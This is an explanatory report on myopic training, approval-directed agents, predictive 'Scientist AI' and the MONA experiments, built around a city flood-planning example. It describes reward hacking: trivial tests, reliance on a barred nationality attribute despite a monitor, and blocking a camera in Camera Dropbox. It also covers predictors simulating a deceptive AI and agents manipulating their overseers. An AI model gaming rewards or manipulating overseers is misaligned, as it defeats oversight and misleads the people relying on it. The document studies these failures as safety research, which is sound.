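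When asked directly about the register, the model predicts the recorded damage, which can differ from the actual damage. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this problem with a camera that someone can tamper with. If the city always picks the plan with the best predicted record, it may pick one under which staff record damage less thoroughly. To avoid that, the city would need access to the model's information about the actual damage. Researchers call the problem of getting this information eliciting latent knowledge, and Hubinger and colleagues assume it is unsolved.

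A predictor also infers things about the past from a condition. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, as they put it, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Such inferences can badly mislead a planner. Suppose half of all rivers are dangerous. On a dangerous river, the chance of a flood over twenty years is 40 percent without a new wall and 20 percent with one. On a calm river, the figures are 10 and 5 percent. Councils build walls on nine in ten dangerous rivers and one in ten calm ones. If a predictor learns only that a council built a wall, it will infer that the river is probably dangerous and put the chance of a flood at 18.5 percent. If it learns only that the council built nothing, its forecast will be 13 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but together they make the wall look harmful, even though it halves the risk on every river. To avoid this, the city would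 have to include in the condition whatever drove the decision, such as the river's flood history.

Asking for the team's report leaves such problems to the team, whose members know the difference between a wall's effect and the reasons for building it. Hubinger and colleagues base most of their case for competitiveness on predicting people in this way. Long-term planning need not give agents an advantage, because people plan too, and a model that predicts capable people should produce plans as good as theirs. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. A twenty-year flood plan is well within that limit.

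They identify several disadvantages even below that ceiling. A predictor uses some of its capacity on details that don't matter to the user, such as which synonym an engineer would choose. They expect this loss to be small, and a condition that fixes the format and style would reduce it. They regard the effect on step-by-step reasoning as more serious. A model that predicts a human author's written reasoning will divide a problem into steps that suit a person, whereas an agent could choose steps that suit its own strengths, perhaps running a thousand small simulations where an engineer would reason from three.

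They also argue that the approach would take little extra computing, since most of the computing used to build the leading models of 2023 went into training them to predict text. But the argument depends on later training only selecting among the model's predictions. If later training turns the predictor into something else, developers would have to stop that training or change it substantially.

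### When the answer wanted is better than any in the data

By default, a predictor asked for a flood plan will write the kind of plan people usually write, even if it has learned enough to write a better one. The obvious remedy is to condition on the plan being exceptionally good. This works as long as the most likely author of such a plan is an exceptionally good engineer.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, suppose AI systems write 1 percent of flood plans, and half of their plans reach a certain standard. If one in five human plans also reaches it, a plan of that standard has only a 2 to 3 percent chance of coming from an AI. If only one in 10,000 human plans reaches it, the chance is about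 98 percent, so when the city asks for a plan that good, the model is most likely predicting what an AI would write.

The change to an AI author is a safety problem because that AI may have its own aims. Even a completely myopic predictor can write what it expects a steering system to write, which brings back the dangerous half of dxu's dilemma. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for this to matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are trying to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do.

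The change also limits quality. The data contain no plans by the imagined author, so the model has to guess what a better planner would write, using only the abilities it has. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of increasingly demanding conditions and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further would add risk without adding capability.

A user can try to keep the author human by adding conditions, for example that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories. But each added condition makes the imagined world less likely. The model may assign some probability to a malign superintelligence already existing and being able to fake anything the user might ask to see. If the conditions are less likely than that, a fake becomes the more likely explanation. Training only on older data, from before such a system was plausible, lowers this probability but leaves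 less training data.

The limit most restricts long research projects. A user might predict one year of work, feed the result back in and ask for the next year. But a year of research appearing overnight is very unlikely, and each repetition makes the whole sequence less likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that this rules out most schemes that feed the answers from some predictions into others, as a tree like HCH does. They prefer to run many short predictions side by side. That could suit the city's surveys of separate streams, but not a study in which each experiment depends on the last. The risk also accumulates across runs. If each run independently has a 1 percent chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the user should expect to encounter one in about a hundred runs.

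### Prediction without a human author

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) proposes a research program, Scientist AI, meant to avoid this limit by asking about the world directly. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. The city would ask for the probability that a wall of a certain height will hold until 2046, without anyone having to imagine an engineer answering.

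Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes changing the training data so that verified facts appear in one form and people's claims in another. If a council's brochure says that a wall will last fifty years, the model learns that the council claimed this. A user can then ask whether the wall will last, rather than what a council would write about it. The model's answer could in principle be better than any human answer in its data, if the data contain enough evidence about walls.

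Bengio believes that users can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That would be valuable for safety, but withheld knowledge still adds to the capability tax. If an adviser has evidence that the ground is sinking but doesn't reveal it, it will recommend a worse wall than a rival that reveals the same evidence.

The program also gives a reason to avoid imitating people at all. *AI Safety* suggests that learning to continue human text may teach models human drives, and that this could explain some odd behavior in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. An HCH imitator would face the same risk because it copies a person at every level. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the program, similarly argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to care about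 the effects of its own outputs.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act). Their design tries to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. TekhneMakre takes the opposite view, that far-sighted thinking brings far-sighted values by strong default.

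The program's main result of 2026 is a mathematical safety case by Bengio and colleagues, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as "a fundamental shift" in safe AI development. The safety case defines consequence-invariance precisely, using a set of transformations called consequence shufflings that change what happens after the model makes its predictions. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ for every shuffling σ, and a training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). In the city's case, the training objective must give the Predictor the same score whether or not the river floods after the city acts on its forecast. Training then does not directly favor a predictor that uses its forecasts to influence the river or the council.

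The definition doesn't require competence. Bengio and colleagues note that constant predictors satisfy it, so a model that set every probability to 50 percent would qualify. Whether a consequence-invariant Predictor can rival a system trained on outcomes depends on its data, its computing power and how well it generalizes, and the safety theorem doesn't measure any of these. A forecast that people act on can also change what it predicts, which makes accuracy harder to define.

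Even an excellent Predictor would need help to write a plan. In an example from *AI Safety*, a separate agentic system proposes deploying a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The city could use one system to propose flood schedules and the Predictor to estimate the losses under each. An agent trained on outcomes might search far more widely than people could, but it might also learn to propose schedules whose harms the Predictor tends to miss.

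## Scoring each answer by its expected long-run value

A developer can have an overseer score the adviser's plan by its expected consequences, instead of comparing the plan with one that engineers would have written. The adviser tries to maximize that one score, called approval, which can reflect twenty years of floods if the overseer thinks that far ahead.

### The approval-directed agent

Christiano proposed this kind of system in December 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, that works for an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behavior, in contrast to goal-directed behavior, in which an agent chooses actions for their expected outcomes.

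He thought approval would make mistakes less dangerous. A system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and has a reason to hide the problem from them. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's actions superficially, Arthur will just do mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever is weaker limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur will pass over an excellent move if Hugh can't see why it is good. Christiano called this a serious problem but thought people could fix it by trial and error.

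For Arthur to make good decisions under uncertainty, Hugh, the overseer, also has to rate how good each action's consequences would be, not just which action is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the expected rating for crossing falls to −0.01 and Arthur takes the detour.

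### Why perfect approval costs nothing

Suppose the city can either patch a leaking pump or survey its drains. The patch saves $1 million this year and nothing afterwards. The survey saves nothing this year but lets the city save $10 million next year. An adviser scored only on this year's savings would recommend the patch. An overseer who foresees both results and uses a discount factor of 0.9 gives the patch an approval score of 1 and the survey 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An adviser that maximizes its immediate approval score therefore recommends the survey, as a far-sighted planner would.

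In general, a perfect approval score for taking action a in situation s equals the optimal action value in reinforcement learning, Q*(s,a). This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* gets the best possible long-run result without looking past the present score. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes the same effect in robot learning. With a perfect estimate of future costs, the learner has to plan only one step ahead, which makes learning much easier.

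The survey deserves an approval of 9 only if the city will act on it. If there is only a 10 percent chance of that, the survey is worth 0.9, and the patch is the better choice. So the overseer has to predict how rivers and pumps will behave and also what later decisions will be made, including what the same system will advise next year.

Richard Ngo showed in 2020 that any approval function can also be turned into a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. If M(s,a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and the action leads to situation s′, the reward is

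R = M(s,a) − γ·max M(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new situation.

In the city's case, the patch leads to a situation with nothing more to gain, so its reward is 1 − 0 = 1. The survey leads to one where the best action has an approval of 10, so its reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Taking that action next year earns 10 − 0 = 10. These rewards match the savings the example started with. The conversion works in every case because an action's long-run value is its reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. This added term cancels the one subtracted in the formula, leaving M. A far-sighted agent trained on R therefore has the same best policy as a one-step agent that maximizes M.

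Ngo used this result to argue against myopic training as a safety measure. If planning ahead helps an agent earn R, it also helps the agent work out which action has the highest M, so training on approval doesn't by itself prevent long-range planning. The same result supports the case that myopic training can be competitive, because ordinary reinforcement learning can't find a better policy than the one that perfect approval rewards.

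Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, asked why anyone with good approval scores would want to convert them into rewards. The overseer has already worked out that the survey deserves credit for next year's savings, and converting the scores makes the agent work that out again. Ngo agreed that after this simple conversion the myopic version would learn better. An approval-trained adviser could therefore be more capable than its non-myopic counterpart if accurate approval were easy to obtain.

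The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence the scoring process. If it can tamper with later scores, only a far-sighted agent gains by preparing to do so, though a myopic agent might still tamper to raise its current score. The difference also depends on how the overseer rates the preparatory steps. As the host of AXRP put it to Lindner, the hope is that far-sighted human overseers won't rate them highly. The MONA experiments test this in small environments.

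Another participant in the discussion of Ngo's argument objected that the equivalence reveals little about danger. Randomly assigned action scores could also be converted into a reward, but that wouldn't show that an agent following the scores would seek power. The participant argued that any claim about what approval leads to should depend on how the overseer decides what to approve.

### What an overseer's mistakes can cost

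Real overseers make mistakes, so suppose each approval may differ from the true long-run value by up to ε. Let a be the best action and b the action the adviser chooses. The adviser chooses b because M(s,b) is at least as high as M(s,a). But M(s,b) can be at most ε above the true value of b, and M(s,a) can be at most ε below the true value of a. It follows that

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) ≤ 2ε.

Suppose a wall would save $60 million and a wetland $50 million. Reviewers who can be wrong by up to $5 million might score both at $55 million. If the adviser then recommends the wetland, the city saves $10 million less than it would with the wall, which is twice the error in each score.

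If the adviser makes every later choice in the same way, the losses add up. Let L be the largest total loss possible from any starting situation. The present choice loses at most 2ε. One step later, the adviser is in a new situation, from which it can lose at most L more, discounted by γ. This gives

L ≤ 2ε + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Singh and Yee (1994) derived this limit in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* by tightening an earlier result. Their main theorem covers errors in the estimated values of situations, and a corollary extends this to the estimated values of actions, which is the relevant case for approval.

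The table gives the bound as a percentage of the maximum return, meaning the highest long-run total that any adviser could earn.

| Largest error in any approval, as a share of the maximum return | Most that can be lost at γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 40% | 200% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

If returns can't be negative, an adviser can't lose more than 100 percent, so the 200 percent bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 20 percent at γ = 0.99, the overseer has to be ten times as accurate as at γ = 0.9.

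A city that asks for one complete plan can lose at most 2ε, the limit for a single answer. If it asks for advice every year for twenty years and doesn't discount the future, it can lose up to 40ε, or $40 million if each yearly approval can be wrong by up to $1 million. The single plan may still be worse, because reviewers are likely to make much larger errors about a twenty-year plan than about one year's decision.

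Lowering γ makes the bound smaller, but it can also hide failures. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted payoff need not mean that a policy nearly succeeded. In their example, the only purpose of a task is to reach a goal, and if γ is low enough, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that does. At γ = 0.9, a $400 million flood forty years away counts as about $6 million today, so an adviser could leave the city exposed to that flood and still have a small discounted loss.

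### How likely the worst case is

An adviser can lose as much as the bound allows. Sun and colleagues construct an example of this, adapted here to the city. Each year, the city chooses whether its pumps will be in good or poor repair next year, and the choice is free. Pumps in poor repair cost $1 million that year. The city should always choose good repair, for a total cost of zero.

Suppose the overseer thinks the two choices cost almost the same and very slightly prefers poor repair. With γ at 0.9, the true difference is $0.9 million, so each approval is off by about $0.45 million. The adviser recommends poor repair every year, at a discounted cost of 2 × 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = $9 million.

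This loss occurs only if the overseer makes nearly the largest possible error every year, underrating the good choice and overrating the bad one. An error that raises every option's approval equally causes no loss, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The adviser also loses nothing when the best option is truly ahead of the others by more than 2ε. The overseer in the example never learns, whereas a real city would see the pump bills after the first bad year and could include them in its next question.

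A more typical loss can be much smaller. Suppose the adviser considers a thousand plans whose savings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $5 million. The reviewers' errors are independent of the savings and follow the same distribution. On average, the top-rated plan will save about $11 million more than the average plan, while the best plan would save about $16 million more, so the city loses about $5 million. The reviewers will also overrate the plan they choose by about $11 million on average, because plans whose errors raise their ratings are more likely to be rated highest.

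This calculation assumes that the errors are independent of what makes a plan score well. A capable adviser might instead find plans that exploit the reviewers' blind spots. The worst-case bound still applies then, but only if ε covers the error on every plan the adviser might consider, even the most misleading. A commenter on Christiano's proposal imagined Arthur showing action sequences to a simulated Hugh until one brainwashed Hugh into approving. Christiano's defenders replied that Arthur should search over single actions, not sequences, and that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process generates the options. They conceded that even a simple generator would find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searched long enough.

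### Reducing the error

In later work on designing rewards, Christiano suggested that overseers compare options directly. He imagined someone trying to measure what a cup of coffee does for Alice by estimating her happiness in a year with and without the coffee, then subtracting. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the effect. Similarly, reviewers who can estimate the total savings from a wall only to within $20 million can't use those totals to choose between two heights whose savings differ by $2 million. If they compare the heights directly, their uncertainty about land prices and future rainfall largely cancels out.

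He proposed training on such comparisons as a game between two agents. Each agent proposes an action, and the overseer judges how much better one action is than the other. The agent with the better action gains that amount, and the other agent loses it. At equilibrium, an agent won't propose anything clearly worse than another option it could think of, even if the overseer's judgments aren't fully consistent.

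Looking further ahead also helps. Sun and colleagues study learners that count the costs of the next k steps and use an imperfect estimate for everything after that. Setting k to 1 gives the myopic case, and an unlimited k gives ordinary reinforcement learning. They prove that the loss is at most proportional to γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), where γ is the discount factor and ε is the estimate's error. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier on ε falls from 9 for one step to about 0.5 for ten steps.

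A training procedure that credits each answer with ten steps of later reward is no longer myopic, but the overseer can instead look ahead ten steps before scoring the answer. If the reviewers have an accurate simulator of the river and can use it to find the best choices for the next ten years, they only need to estimate the value of what happens after that. At γ = 0.9, about 35 percent of the error in that estimate carries over into the approval score.

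Sun and colleagues also tested learners with rough value estimates on simulated robots and other control tasks. They trained an expert and learned the estimates from a batch of its demonstrations. On Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the one-step learner did well on average. On Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upward, learners that looked further ahead did much better. The one-step learner learned very little on four tasks with continuous movements, where good performance required looking ahead over about 20 to 30 percent of the task.

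They attribute those failures to inaccurate estimates, because the demonstrations may have covered only a small part of what the robots could encounter. Unlike a value estimate learned from a few demonstrations, a flood reviewer can reason about an unfamiliar plan. The experiments still show that one-step scoring can hurt performance substantially in practice when the scores are poor.

The city can't calculate its overseer's ε, because that would require knowing the true long-run value of every option. Singh and Yee describe a check that requires only the estimates. Suppose the reviewers value the city's present position at $60 million, and think the best available action would save $2 million this year and lead to a position worth $63 million next year. At γ = 0.9, the present position should then be worth 2 + 0.9 × 63 = $58.7 million, which is $1.3 million less than the reviewers' estimate.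 If no such gap exceeds λ, then ε is at most λ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak, since at γ = 0.9 a largest gap of $1 million only limits the error to $10 million and the loss to $200 million. But the city could learn from large gaps, without waiting for a flood, that the reviewers' judgments can't all be right.

### Ngo's objection and Shah's replies

Ngo's main objection to the competitiveness of approval was that the overseer has to do the hardest part of the work, which is knowing beforehand which actions will lead to a good outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer only has to recognize a good outcome, and training finds the actions that lead to it. Ngo thought approval therefore required an overseer more intelligent than the agent, perhaps significantly so. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. A simple reward for winning was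 enough to train it, and he thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if the developers had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

He also described an agent that sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Ordinary training lets the overseer give it a reward of zero and wait for the response. If the response shows that the email worked, a high reward at that point also reinforces the decision to send it, so the overseer never needs to predict the response. Ngo made the same point about judging a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a startup idea after someone has built the company.

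The objection is weaker for a twenty-year flood plan. Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action, and that leaving the prediction to the agent means trusting it to share people's idea of what is good. Ngo had already accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must involve predictions, however developers train the agent. He had also said that he was mainly discussing agents that act in the world, and that his arguments apply less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories.

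A non-myopic rival would keep an advantage in decisions whose results arrive quickly or can be simulated. It might learn from thousands of simulated floods that a wetland fills with silt after six years, even if no reviewer had thought of silt. Shah said that in his comparison of the two methods, overseers have the same information when they give feedback. Reviewers could therefore run the simulator on a proposed plan, see the silt, and give the plan a lower approval score. They would have to do this for each plan they score, whereas the rival's reward function would work automatically.

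Shah also suggested that the overseer let the agent act for a while, observe the results and then approve each action separately. Ngo called this semi-myopia. The training would not pass credit backward, but the overseer would know how the recipient had responded before scoring the email. Ngo agreed that this would reduce the competitive disadvantage. However, if a series of actions had misled the overseer into thinking the result was wonderful, the overseer would approve every action in the series, so the agent would again have an incentive to manipulate over many steps. Shah replied that an overseer worried about manipulation over a given number of steps should score the actions before that many steps have passed. By the definitions used here, a score given after seeing the response is outcome feedback, so an email agent trained this way would not have a myopic objective.

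### Whether accurate approval is any safer

Shah accepted some loss of performance mainly because a small error in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while a small error in approval probably won't. He cited an AI in a boat-racing game that went around in circles because circling earned it reward. He argued that a person scoring the boat's individual actions would not have approved of this.

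Ngo doubted that the difference would remain in a competitive system. Suppose an overseer approves of actions to the extent that they should lead to more berries. If gaining power helps the agent collect berries and the overseer predicts this correctly, the agent earns approval for gaining power, just as it would under a reward for berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo answered that a reward designer who was equally able to notice this behavior could penalize it too.

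Ngo also argued that good approval may expose the supervisor to manipulation. He imagined an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the novel. A detailed prediction would include the propaganda, which may sway the supervisor to give the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training would then reinforce the manipulative plan, even though each score covers only one paragraph.

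A vaguer prediction might protect the supervisor from manipulation, but Ngo thought it would also be too vague to train a competitive system. For example, a supervisor overseeing the construction of a rocket couldn't reward the agent for making the right bolts without predicting which ones the rocket would need months later. Ngo thought it possible but unlikely that a prediction would be accurate enough for building the rocket and still too rough to reproduce the manipulation.

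The argument applies more to yearly advice than to a single written plan. When the city's reviewers score a complete plan, they don't have to predict what the adviser will write next. A persuasive plan can still fool them, but any persuasion is in the document they are checking. If the adviser answers every year, the right score for this year's advice depends partly on what the adviser will recommend later, so Ngo's problem applies again.

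### Making the overseer stronger

When Ngo asked how anyone could supervise a task like Go at a superhuman level, Shah pointed to amplification and debate. In amplification, a person scores the next model's answers with the current model's help, much as Hugh does in iterated distillation and amplification. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. The judge and one debater together oversee the other debater, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

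Both methods aim to keep the overseer more capable than the model it trains. The model is still useful because it is faster than the overseer. Shah said that such a model could be superhuman while still being less capable than its overseer. It could propose strategies that no one had thought of, provided the overseer would have come up with them given enough time. He conceded that if developers wanted an agent more capable than its overseer, they would be relying on the agent to generalize well, and myopic training would have little advantage over ordinary training.

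Ngo thought amplification was an important research direction but saw no reason to use it for approval. An amplified overseer could also produce rewards for ordinary training, then issue new ones when it noticed that earlier judgments were wrong. He expected this to make evaluation more accurate or less laborious on many tasks. By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was about whether an overseer can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and learned rules, and that an overseer smarter than its agent could do so too. Ngo said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

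An amplified overseer may still not know something the model has learned. Christiano described a case in which an action works well but the reason is hard to find. Suppose the adviser has learned from thousands of flood records that a certain kind of culvert fails after a dry autumn. If the reviewers don't know this and can't work it out, they will undervalue a plan that avoids such culverts. Christiano said that an approval-directed agent isn't competitive by default if a model trained on historical data could predict good consequences that the overseer can't.

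The reviewers could approve anything that has worked before, even if they don't understand it. But then they might reward a plan that only seems to have worked, for example because it made the gauges less sensitive. Christiano gave the example of an agent that is supposed to protect its user's computers from attack but might instead hide the attacks. He called the problem of giving the overseer enough of the agent's knowledge "informed oversight", and thought amplification wouldn't work unless it was solved.

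A strong overseer also takes a lot of resources. Christiano's rule was that if judging an answer takes ten times the resources of producing one, developers should judge fewer than one answer in ten. Training would take eleven times the resources of generating the answers alone if developers judged every answer, but only 10 percent more if they judged one in a hundred. The model would then have far fewer scores to learn from, and one commentator worried that they might not contain enough information to identify what the overseer wants.

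### Recognizing a plan without being able to write it

The overseer can approve a good plan without being able to write it. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan, then suggests next steps as circumstances change. It pursues only the reward for its immediate suggestion and isn't powerful enough to take control of the reward process. If the person can recognize good next steps without being able to think of them, the AI's best way to get that reward may be to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars.

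Suppose the best plan an adviser can find would save the city $100 million, while the best plan the reviewers could write would save $60 million. If the reviewers can judge the savings from every plan the adviser considers to within $5 million, then by the error bound, the adviser's top-rated plan saves at least $90 million. Christiano's limit still applies, but it depends on how well the overseer can judge plans, and the overseer may be much better at judging plans than at producing them.

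Carlsmith considers the objection that a result this hard to reach must have come from a superhuman AI optimizing for a long-term goal, with the dangers that involves. He accepts that the AI is in some sense applying its abilities to the distant goal, but says it does so only in the way that the short-term supervision rewards, and that its own aim is still the immediate reward. If the AI convinces the person to reward bad plans, he expects those plans to look good and fail, rather than be optimized for an AI takeover.

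He lists four reasons someone could accept this reasoning and still be pessimistic:

- The long-term tasks that AI safety requires may be too hard for people even to check. He mentions Yudkowsky's example of building steerable nanotechnology.
- Developers may not have enough control over what their systems want to build one that cares only about short-term reward.
- Someone may be able to turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term optimizer fairly easily.
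- The method may work but still be unable to compete with training systems directly on long-term results.

Carlsmith calls all four concerns fair and says he shares the one about conversion. The concern about checking challenges his example most directly, because the example assumes that the person can tell which plans are effective, legal and ethical. That assumption may be reasonable for many next steps in a business, where a lawyer can review a contract and an accountant can check the costs. How well people can judge longer plans before seeing the results is an empirical question.

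His argument also doesn't require the short-term system to be as good as its rival. He thinks much useful safety research, such as finding bugs in code, running short experiments and writing papers under supervision, doesn't seem to require AI systems with especially long-term goals. But he expects that people may well train systems with such goals anyway, because they want results such as a company being as profitable as possible in a year.

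## What the MONA experiments show about safety and performance

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the most direct test of short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. Farquhar and colleagues released the work in January 2025 and published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They built three small tasks, each with a reward that an agent could exploit, and trained agents on them with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. They then compared the reward the agents earned with how well the agents did what the designers wanted.

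### What each objective gives an agent reason to control

At step i, each method favors the action with the highest expected value of a different sum:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here r is the reward from the task itself, and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, which in this formula covers only how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. In the choice between patching a pump and surveying the drains, patching has a reward of 1 and an approval of 0, while surveying has a reward of 0 and an approval of 9. In the language-model experiments, a single grade at each step serves as both reward and approval.

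Farquhar and colleagues prove which parts of the future each objective gives an agent an incentive to control, meaning that the agent could raise its score by controlling them directly. Their proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive to control a part of the future exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that part, to something that counts toward the agent's score.

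Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state and reward and, through that state, every later state and reward. All those rewards count toward the agent's objective, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the present reward and approval count. The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows that a MONA agent therefore has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but nothing later.

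The theorem assumes that later events do not affect the approval, and one of the experiments shows what happens when that assumption fails.

### Writing tests, then code

The first task imitates work that developers can't fully check, so they rely on the AI for part of the evaluation. The model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. A second model grades whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The first model then writes code, and its reward is mainly the share of its own tests that the code passes.

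The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which change chance details such as the order of the data.

Ordinary training produced a high measured reward but poor results on good held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests, and its code for the sorting problem did sort the list.

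Both agents received a grade for their tests, so feedback on individual steps wasn't enough to prevent the hack. Under ordinary training, the agent could accept a worse test grade to make the second step easier, because the test grade had only a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Losing a fifth of the marks for test quality lowered the total reward by 0.02, while passing one more test in ten raised it by 0.1.

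Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lindner why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that if the grader scored only correctness, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests over trivial ones or the reverse, and the choice would depend on the model's initial habits. But he suspected that the grader also favored more thorough tests, despite its instructions. He thought this was a fair imitation of a human reviewer, who would find ten identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them. The team didn't try a grader that scored only correctness, so it is unclear how much of MONA's success depended on this preference.

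MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In this task, the agent could write code that listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner said this sometimes happened with MONA, though more often with ordinary training, and that a penalty for long code discouraged it. He thinks such hacks are easier to catch because the agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten.

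In this task, the myopic agent did better than the other agent on the held-out tests. The other agent did worse because it was so effective at pursuing a reward that was a bad guide to programming.

### Deciding on loans

In the second task, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. Another model monitors the summary and penalizes any reference to nationality. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

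The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicted the label every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. An agent that used only the finances could therefore average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Over five seeds, MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and ordinary training exceeded it. Both kinds of agent almost never triggered the monitor. To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The MONA agent's score hardly moved, but the ordinary agent's fell sharply because it had come to depend on the barred attribute despite the monitor.

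The MONA agent earns less measured reward than the agent it is compared with entirely because the other agent uses information that the designers had ruled out. A bank that looked only at measured reward would wrongly conclude that MONA had made the worse agent.

The task is weak evidence about the value of far-sighted approval. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. The first grade also didn't reward useful summaries. Lindner told Filan that the agent probably did well because the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything that seemed to matter. He would expect performance to drop with a long application and a short summary, unless the overseer also graded whether the summary included the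 relevant facts. A city that asks an adviser which measurements to record for the next ten years faces a harder problem than the agent did, because it can't record everything and needs someone to judge now what will matter later.

### Blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, let the researchers study more steps than they could with language models. An agent moves around a small grid, usually 4×4, and is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, up to a limit of 50 moves. If it pushes a box in after 8 moves, it earns 0.92. But it can also block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. If this takes 20 moves, it earns 1.80.

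Farquhar and colleagues created the approval by computing a policy that did the task as intended, then calculating how much reward that policy would collect from each position. Blocking the camera gained no approval because the well-behaved policy wouldn't then push in a second box. An overseer like this doesn't need to recognize that blocking the camera sets up a trick, as long as it sees no use in blocking it.

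The researchers varied how many steps of reward counted toward each action, from one (MONA) to fifty (ordinary reinforcement learning). With exact approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Lindner explained that agents start doing this when the horizon is long enough to connect blocking the camera with the extra reward. When blocking the camera could take up to three boxes, the hacking began only at longer horizons.

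They also added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some range of horizons gave good performance without hacking. Lindner gave five to fifteen steps as a rough example of such a range and said he was surprised by how little the errors hurt. When the researchers removed the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all but was less likely to hack than with very noisy approval.

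The results with noisy overseers are encouraging, but the remedy for poor approval was to make the agent less myopic. The researchers could also see at what horizon hacking began and choose a shorter one. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and, according to Farquhar and colleagues, would have to guess conservatively.

Random errors are also relatively harmless, because they are unlikely to keep favoring the steps that set up a subtle hack. Lindner told Filan that a systematic bias toward such steps could do more damage. He said it is an open question whether overseers have this bias, but he expected that they usually don't. For example, if a flood reviewer always trusts the damage register, averaging many of that reviewer's scores won't remove the bias.

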